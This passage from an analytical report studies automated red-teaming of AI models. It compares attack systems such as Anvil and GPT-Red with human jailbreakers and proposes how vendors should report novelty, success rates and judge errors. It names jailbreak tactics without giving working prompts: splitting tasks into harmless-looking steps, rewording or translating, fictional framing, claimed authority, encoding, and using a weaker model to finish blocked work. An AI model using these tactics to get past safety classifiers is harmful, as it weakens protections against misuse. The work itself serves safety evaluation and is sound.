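Anthropic also compared the quality of the jailbreaks. It tested Anvil against three generations of classifiers, using the eight questions from its biology bounties, which ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that Anvil beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs of question and classifier generation, and matched it in the other.

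Beating the best submission from a whole bounty programme is normally hard, but Anvil could have done it with a fairly modest jailbreak on any questions for which people had found little or nothing, as happened in the seven-week bounty. Anvil would also have had an advantage if people had written their submissions for one generation of classifier and Anthropic replayed them against another, because Anvil could adapt to each generation directly.

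Anvil did better on universal jailbreaks too. Anthropic compared the two best human candidates from the latest bounty with three from Anvil. Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case.

To compare tactics, researchers sampled the human and Anvil attacks. Claude then described the strategies and sorted them into 54 clusters, 30 of which contained both human and Anvil attacks. Anvil had the higher average score in 21 of those. This is the best evidence that Anvil is more skilled, because each comparison holds the general tactic constant. But the human averages cover many bounty participants, including beginners who made clumsy attempts, so the best human testers may well match or beat Anvil at tactics they specialise in.

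Much of Anvil's skill seems to be persistence. In the cybersecurity tests, it mainly used two familiar tactics: splitting a task into steps that each looked harmless, and rewording or translating a request until one version got through. More than 84% of its sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to find the limits of what the classifier allowed. People could use the same tactics, but few would want to keep trying for two days without a break.

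OpenAI found a similar advantage when it compared GPT-Red with people. It took scenarios from the late-2025 prompt-injection competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had AI models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often as the human contestants when it wrote its attacks without trying them on the target. It did better when it could test and revise them, and GPT-Red did best by a wide margin.

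The scenario, the attacker's goal and the place for the malicious text were fixed in advance, so the test measured how well each attacker carried out a task that somebody else had designed. GPT-Red had also trained against earlier OpenAI models, perhaps including GPT-5.1, so it may have had a lot of practice on the target or closely related models. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

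### Tactics that only one side found

Of Anvil's 54 clusters, 24 contained attacks from only one side, which is some evidence on this point. The scores here come from Anthropic's own grading, as 智东西 reports them.

| Who used the strategy | Clusters | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil's average was higher in 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median 0.65 |

Anvil used 36 clusters, and six of them (17%) were missing from the human sample. People used 48, and 18 of them (38%) were missing from Anvil's sample. With Anvil alone, Anthropic would have missed three times as many clusters as with people alone.

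Some of these differences could be accidents of sampling, because a tactic that one side rarely used could be missing from its sample and look exclusive to the other. Searching the full records for the 24 one-sided clusters would show how many were really exclusive.

The sorting is another weak point, because Claude both wrote Anvil's attacks and defined the clusters. It may have missed what was different about an unusual human attack, for example. Blind labelling by people would be a useful check.

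It is also unclear how many of Anvil's strategies were its own, because researchers could supply some at the start. Some of the 30 shared clusters may have come from those suggestions. Even the six that only Anvil used could include a strategy that a researcher had suggested but no sampled bounty participant had tried. A log of each session's starting strategies would show which ones researchers supplied.

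The six may already have been in use elsewhere, like GPT-Red's forged reasoning. Anthropic compared them only with a sample of human attacks on its own biology safeguards, not with papers, forums or attacks on other companies' models.

The gap in median scores is hard to interpret. With six clusters, the median depends entirely on the middle two. There is also no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity, as Anthropic acknowledges, so another organisation might score the same attacks differently.

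The low human scores might also reflect poor execution of good ideas. Anvil usually got better results from the tactics that both it and people used, so it might do the same with the 18 that only people used. Anthropic could test this by giving Anvil those 18 as starting strategies. If their scores rose well above 0.38, the people had found useful tactics and lacked only the time or skill to develop them. If the scores stayed low, those tactics may not have been worth exploring.

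Anthropic set the target, built the system, ran the comparison and judged the result. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) points out that the company presented no independent validation and that the tests covered a narrow set of challenges. In Anthropic's favour, it published its criterion in February, before any of the bounties in the comparison began. Anvil's findings had to be "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. Anvil could meet that criterion by finding more severe versions of familiar attacks, without finding any new tactics.

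Franco's campaign was more independent, since it succeeded without a human expert. But it also doesn't show whether automated systems find attacks that human testers miss, because no people attacked the same goals for comparison.

### Frozen attacks and live testers

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and then replayed the competition's human-written attacks on it. None of them worked, although the judge had wrongly marked one as a success. This could be taken as a sign that human testers have little left to add. GPT-Red still succeeded in the same setting, on less than 4% of its attempts.

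This suggests that training on machine-written attacks can also protect a model against many human ones. But the human attacks were months old and their writers had never seen GPT-5.6, while GPT-Red could adapt to it. A fair comparison would require paying people to write new attacks against GPT-5.6, with as many tries as GPT-Red had and the same information about the model's behaviour.

A fixed set of test attacks can make defences look stronger than they are, as Anthropic's records of real traffic show. 智东西 reports that while Anthropic was improving its defences against reasoning leaks, the share of fixed test attacks that got past them fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Real attempts to extract reasoning from Opus 5 still succeeded 8.1% of the time, down from 18.6%. Outsiders may have been using tactics that were missing from the fixed set, although the two figures could also cover different versions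 of the defences. On Fable 5.1, the success rate of real attempts fell from 33.8% to zero. Anthropic made other improvements over the same period, so it doesn't attribute all of the progress to Anvil.

### Attacks outside the rules

People can also change the problem they are given. In the cybersecurity comparison, Anthropic offered outside experts six tasks on each of four protected models, or 24 combinations. The experts tried 22 and reported success on 11. Anthropic checked the records and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a second AI model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run the attack code.

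Anthropic counted an attack as successful only if the protected model carried out every step itself. By that standard the experts were left with two successes, while Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations and took between half an hour and 3.5 hours to find its first break in each.

The strict definition makes sense for measuring the protected model's safeguards, since a task that another model completed is weak evidence of how well they work. But a real attacker doesn't have to follow the rules of the test, and using a second model is an obvious choice. Somebody deciding how much the safeguards reduce the risk of an attack would want to know about all 11 cases, and an automated comparison that recorded only valid successes would have left out nine.

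## How vendors should report generated attacks

Clients rely on the vendor's report to understand a red-teaming campaign. Published reports usually include plenty of detail about how often attacks worked, but very little about whether the attacks were new.

### What vendors and developers disclose

Many of the published figures come from Gray Swan, the start-up that ran the late-2025 prompt-injection competition. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. Some of these developers also sponsor the prizes in its contests, so Gray Swan depends commercially on companies whose models it tests.

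Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, an account of the tests on the model before release, is unusually detailed. Gray Swan attacked coding agents with Shade, a generator that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded on 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 scenarios. With an extra filter for prompt injections, it succeeded on 2.05% of attempts, and at least once in 18 scenarios. Anthropic also discloses that Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios, and corrects an error in earlier cards, which labelled runs as having no reasoning when the model had been reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews a newer card that followed in November.

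Anthropic doesn't say how many tactics produced Shade's roughly 700 successes, or whether any of those tactics were new. Many of the successes were probably variants of known attacks, because Gray Swan trains Shade partly on techniques from its own contests.

Another test in the card could only use old attacks. Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks that people had written for its contests, after removing duplicates and choosing ones that transferred well. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of beating Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15.

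The card is more informative about a smaller set of results. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 candidate breaks. According to Anthropic, one was a permitted request, and in the other ten the testers had split the task into pieces that its policy allows. Only four of those ten led to a working exploit, each with help from a weaker model. Readers learn much more from this breakdown than from "11 successes" or "no successes", although Anthropic is describing a test of its own safeguards.

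Other developers have disclosed less. VentureBeat compared four developers in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI has since added results for GPT-Red's attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent reads. A single rate for "prompt injection" would not have shown this 75-fold difference.

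Vendors' summaries tend to lead with a large total or a single score. Dziemian (2026) leads Gray Swan's announcement of the competition's results with the total, more than 272,000 attacks. The research paper by Dziemian and colleagues is more useful for judging novelty because it sorts the attacks by tactic. The security vendor Reco gives Fable an overall risk score of 0.044. It describes the test as 10 agent snapshots times 99 scenarios times 3 surfaces, "= 431 adversarial evaluations", but those numbers multiply to 2,970. Either Reco ran only some of the combinations or the arithmetic is wrong. None of these figures shows how many separate weaknesses Reco found.

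### What the guidance asks for

The security non-profit OWASP has a guide meant to help companies choosing an AI red-teaming vendor tell meaningful testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the guide treats novel findings from custom testing as a good sign and warns about vendors that pass off stock jailbreak libraries as original work. Under the guide, vendors should also provide reproducible results, have people check serious findings, and use scores the buyer can understand.

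These are sensible requests, but neither OWASP's summary nor Help Net Security's account explains how a buyer could tell a novel finding from a stock one. A vendor could run its library of stock attacks through a rewriting model and present the results as custom work.

Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, has a similar gap. Its 2024 risk profile for generative AI recommends red-teaming against attacks such as prompt injection, but includes no test for whether an attack is new. More recently, NIST described red-teaming competitions as contests "to develop new attacks". "New" probably means only newly written here, since the successful attacks in the late-2025 competition included 63 near-identical ones by one participant.

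### Why a success rate isn't enough

Suppose that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. A vendor could truthfully report the same weakness as a 1% or a 63% success rate, depending on whether it counts attempts or goals.

Real attempts aren't independent, so a client can't convert between the success rate for one attempt and the rate for many. In The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate against Opus 4.5 is 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the last two rates would be 38% and 99%. The real rates are probably lower because some targets break easily while others almost never do. Shade's results have the same pattern. At 9.26% per attempt, 200 independent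 attempts would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but nine were never broken. A vendor should therefore report the success rate at several attempt limits.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. Its example is a published comparison between GCG and Generation Exploitation, an attack that samples replies under many settings. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, but it got 392 tries at each request while GCG got one. A request that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

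Sometimes repeated tries alone explain most of an attack's success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times, with the randomness of its replies turned up. Their judge recorded at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues tested had reached 88% on this model with about the same number of tries, although with a different judge. Repeating the plain request takes little effort, and a vendor that skips this check can't tell how much its generator contributed.

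The generator's version can matter even more. After the test described above, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports that Shade's success rate on the same 40 scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, and from 9.26% to 56.87% against Fable 5.1. The change of version reversed which model appeared safer, from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1.

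It can also be unclear which model the rate describes. In the first coding test, Anthropic's filters diverted about 95% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. None of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% rate fairly describes the product, but retraining Fable 5.1 would not lower it, because all the successful attacks were on requests diverted to Opus 4.8.

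Missing replies also complicate comparisons between models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that TAP succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5, but Fable 5 often returned nothing. Among attempts that got a reply, the rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Both pairs of figures are valid, because returning no reply does protect against harm, but a client needs both to understand where the protection comes from.

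Even with all these corrections, a success rate does not measure coverage. The PIPETTE experiments showed that a generator with more successes can produce worse training material.

### Errors by the judge

The rates so far depend on the judge being right. Let α be the true success rate, h the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the recorded rate will on average be

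hα + f(1 − α)

In one example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each. But the recorded success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge labels more harmless replies as harmful on one model and misses more harmful replies on the other. The vendor therefore has to check both kinds of error separately for each target model, because the judge's overall accuracy doesn't show this difference.

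False positives distort the recorded success rate most when attacks rarely work. If the true success rate is 1% and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the recorded rate is about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes are false positives.

Repeated attempts make this worse, because a generator that retries until the judge records a success gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at random, 100 attempts per goal will produce a recorded success on about 63% of goals, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

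A judge's error rate seems to vary widely between attack campaigns. In Franco's figures, the five-judge panel confirmed 93.8% of the successes flagged during TAP's attack on Fable 5.1, but only 15.5% of those from PAIR's attack on Opus 4.8. A vendor that measured its judge's error rate in one campaign and applied it to the other would badly misestimate how many attacks succeeded.

The panel looked only at flagged replies, so it couldn't find successes that the first scorer had missed. A human check should therefore sample recorded failures as well as successes. Reviewers also need to read whole replies. Franco found that about a fifth of a small sample of confirmed successes began with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content.

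### Crashes are not bugs

Software testers have faced a similar counting problem. A fuzzer is a program that feeds altered inputs to other software until something crashes. One bug can cause thousands of crashes, much as one tactic can produce thousands of successful prompts.

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems with every evaluation. In one experiment, they collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL, a popular fuzzer, had counted as unique. They then applied the fixes that the software's developers had made later, checked which crashes each fix stopped, and found that nine fixes stopped all of them.

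Grouping crashes automatically helped, but not enough. A common method, which compares the functions running at the time of the crash, still produced about 46 supposedly different crashes for each bug. In five cases, it would also have discarded a bug's only crash as a duplicate of another bug's.

Red-teaming vendors shouldn't count each successful prompt as a separate finding. They also shouldn't delete every prompt that a clustering program marks as a duplicate, because one of them could be the only example of a new tactic. Somebody should read the prompts that fit their cluster worst to check for this.

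Grouping attacks by the fix that stops them is useful for language models as well as software, and Mao and colleagues did something close to this with their patches for families of weaknesses. But it is less reliable for models. A software patch usually changes a few lines, while training a model to resist one tactic may also make it resist unrelated ones, so two attacks stopped by the same round of training may still be separate findings. If a narrow filter or instruction stops both, that is clearer evidence that they belong together.

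### A report form

A good report should include the facts that changed the results in these studies. Most take one line each to record if the vendor logs them from the start. The form below is filled in for an invented vendor that tested a bank's customer assistant and recorded 4,000 successes.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Generator and version | Tree search, version 2.3 |
| Seeds | 40 public prompts, plus 12 tactics in the attacker's instructions |
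| Attacker model | Open-weight model with training data up to March 2026 |
| Target and access | The assistant as customers use it, with filters on and no fallback model; black-box |
| Query budget | 500 goals with 100 attempts each, continuing after a success |
| Judge and checked error rate | One model flagged 4,000 replies and a stricter panel confirmed 3,000; people disagreed with 6 of 200 confirmed successes and found 1 harmful reply among 500 recorded failures |
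| Success rate | 6% of attempts; 3% of goals after one attempt, 18% after 10 and 42% after 100 |
| Reproduction rate | 2,400 of the 3,000 prompts worked again in at least one of five replays |
| Successes by tactic | Five tactics, with an effective number of 2.7 |
| Reference set | 310 public attacks and the bank's own incident records, as of 1 November 2026 |
| Baseline replay | 22 of the 310 public attacks still work; repeating the plain request 100 times succeeds on 2% of goals |
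| Transfer | Ten prompts per finding (or all, if fewer) replayed unchanged on two other models |

When vendors report the seeds, they must include everything in the attacker model's instructions. Otherwise, a tactic suggested in the instructions may look like one the model discovered, as gradual escalation probably did in ATTCK-R. Vendors should also report the model's training cutoff, because the model may remember attacks published before that date.

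Vendors should give the date of their reference set, though even a current set has gaps. For instance, Kahn reports that Gray Swan runs private contests whose participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

Each finding then gets one of four labels:

- **Known attack:** a version from the reference set still works on the target.
- **Variant:** the tactic is in the reference set, but the listed versions fail and the generator's version works.
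- **New combination:** the attack joins known tactics in a way that isn't in the reference set, and each part fails on its own.
- **New tactic, no match found:** two people working separately couldn't match the attack to anything in the reference set.

The baseline replay separates a known attack from a variant. A variant usually means that a fix exists but is too narrow. "No match found" is deliberately cautious wording because it describes only the result of a search, and someone may still have used the tactic before.

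Whether an attack is labeled a variant or a new tactic depends on how broad the entries in the reference set are. Forged reasoning, for example, would be a variant under a broad entry for imitating a trusted source, but a new tactic if the entries were narrower. The vendor should therefore attach the reference set to the report.

### From 4,000 successes to five findings

The hypothetical vendor's count shrinks in three steps. Re-judging removes 1,000 successes. The original judge wrongly flagged only about 2% of harmless replies, but there were so many harmless replies that these errors made up a quarter of the successes it recorded.

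Next, the vendor replays the remaining 3,000 prompts five times each, and 600 never work again. It sets these aside but doesn't delete them, because a prompt that works one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five replays in a row. People check the 600 for unfamiliar tactics and find none.

Finally, the vendor sorts the other 2,400 by tactic.

| Finding | Prompts | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
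| Fictional character | 1,450 | Known attack | The public prompt still works |
| Claimed authority | 600 | Variant | All 14 public versions fail, but the reworded ones work |
| Rarer language with a claimed emergency | 300 | New combination | Each half alone fails 50 times out of 50; together they work 15 times out of 50 |
| Encoded request | 49 | Known attack | The public prompt still works |
| Unusual use of the bank's complaint form | 1 | New tactic, no match found | Neither reader could match it to the reference set |

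The fifth finding is based on a single prompt, so it needs more testing before the bank acts on it. The vendor writes 30 new prompts that use the complaint form in the same way, and 11 succeed. When it removes only the form from each prompt, none succeed, so the attack seems to depend on the form. If all 30 had failed, the vendor should have reported one unexplained success instead of a tactic.

In the transfer test, the fictional character and the new combination also work on both other models, so the vendor should consider warning those models' developers. The complaint-form attack works on neither, as expected, since those models have no such form.

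The bank gets a report of two known attacks, one variant, one new combination and one apparently new tactic. It can still have all 4,000 prompts for training or testing, but the report no longer presents that number as a count of discoveries. The success rate is also more informative. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, nearly every goal would have been achieved within 100 attempts, but only 42% were. The bank should look at what those goals have in common.

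### Novelty and severity

The bank can't use the label to decide what to fix first. If the complaint-form attack only makes the assistant write rude replies, while the old fictional-character attack makes it explain how to get around fraud checks, the bank should start with the old attack.

Anthropic's 2026 draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale shows clearly why novelty and severity need separate entries. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four things:

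- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4. Assessors can raise the level but can't lower it.

A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets zero. A famous jailbreak therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical new one, which makes sense because far more people can use the famous one. The formula that Wei and colleagues used adds points for novelty, so it would rank the new jailbreak higher.

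A very original jailbreak can also be harmless. If it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, Anthropic's scale puts it at level 0, whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe, but it would now be rated level 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Vendors should therefore date their severity ratings as well as their claims of novelty.

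Prompt counts don't measure severity either. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a single jailbreak technique led to US export controls in 2026. Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases.

The scale is still a draft and covers only cybersecurity, so the bank's vendor would need a different measure for fraud advice or rude replies. Whatever measure it uses, the vendor should report severity in its own column next to the novelty label.

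### Objections

Detailed reports can help attackers. Anthropic's scale implies that publishing a secret technique makes it more severe, because it becomes easier to find. But most of the form contains nothing an attacker could use. A vendor can give the full prompts to the client and publish only the set-up, the labels and the counts. New tactics need more care, since a skilled attacker might be able to reconstruct one from a one-sentence description. The vendor can publicly report that it found a new tactic and withhold the description until the affected developers have had time to respond.

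AI red-teaming doesn't yet have settled rules for disclosure. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) lists responsible disclosure among the practices that conventional security testing has and AI red-teaming lacks, and recommends extending existing security institutions to AI where possible. Until that happens, the vendor and client should agree before the campaign whom they will tell, and when, if a finding affects other companies.

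A more serious objection is that comparing thousands of prompts with hundreds of known attacks takes time, and the result is never certain. But people don't have to read every prompt. If software sorts the invented vendor's 2,400 prompts into 40 clusters, two people who each spend 15 minutes per cluster need 20 hours between them, plus some time for the prompts that fit badly. That is manageable for a large campaign but may not be for a small one. A vendor with fewer resources can write "novelty not assessed" and make no claim about discoveries, which is respectable and much better than calling every success new.

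Some clients only want regression tests, which check whether old attacks still fail after an update. These clients have no reason to pay for a novelty search, and the attacks should stay the same across releases so that the results are comparable. The rise in the persuasion attack's success from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 shows that such tests can find important problems. The vendor should sell this work as regression testing and still report the target's settings, the judge's errors and the reproduction rate, because all of these can change a result even when the attacks stay the same.

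Even these clients would probably benefit from an occasional search with a generator that adapts to the model because, as Anthropic warns, fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The successful attacks from each search can then go into the regression set for the next release.
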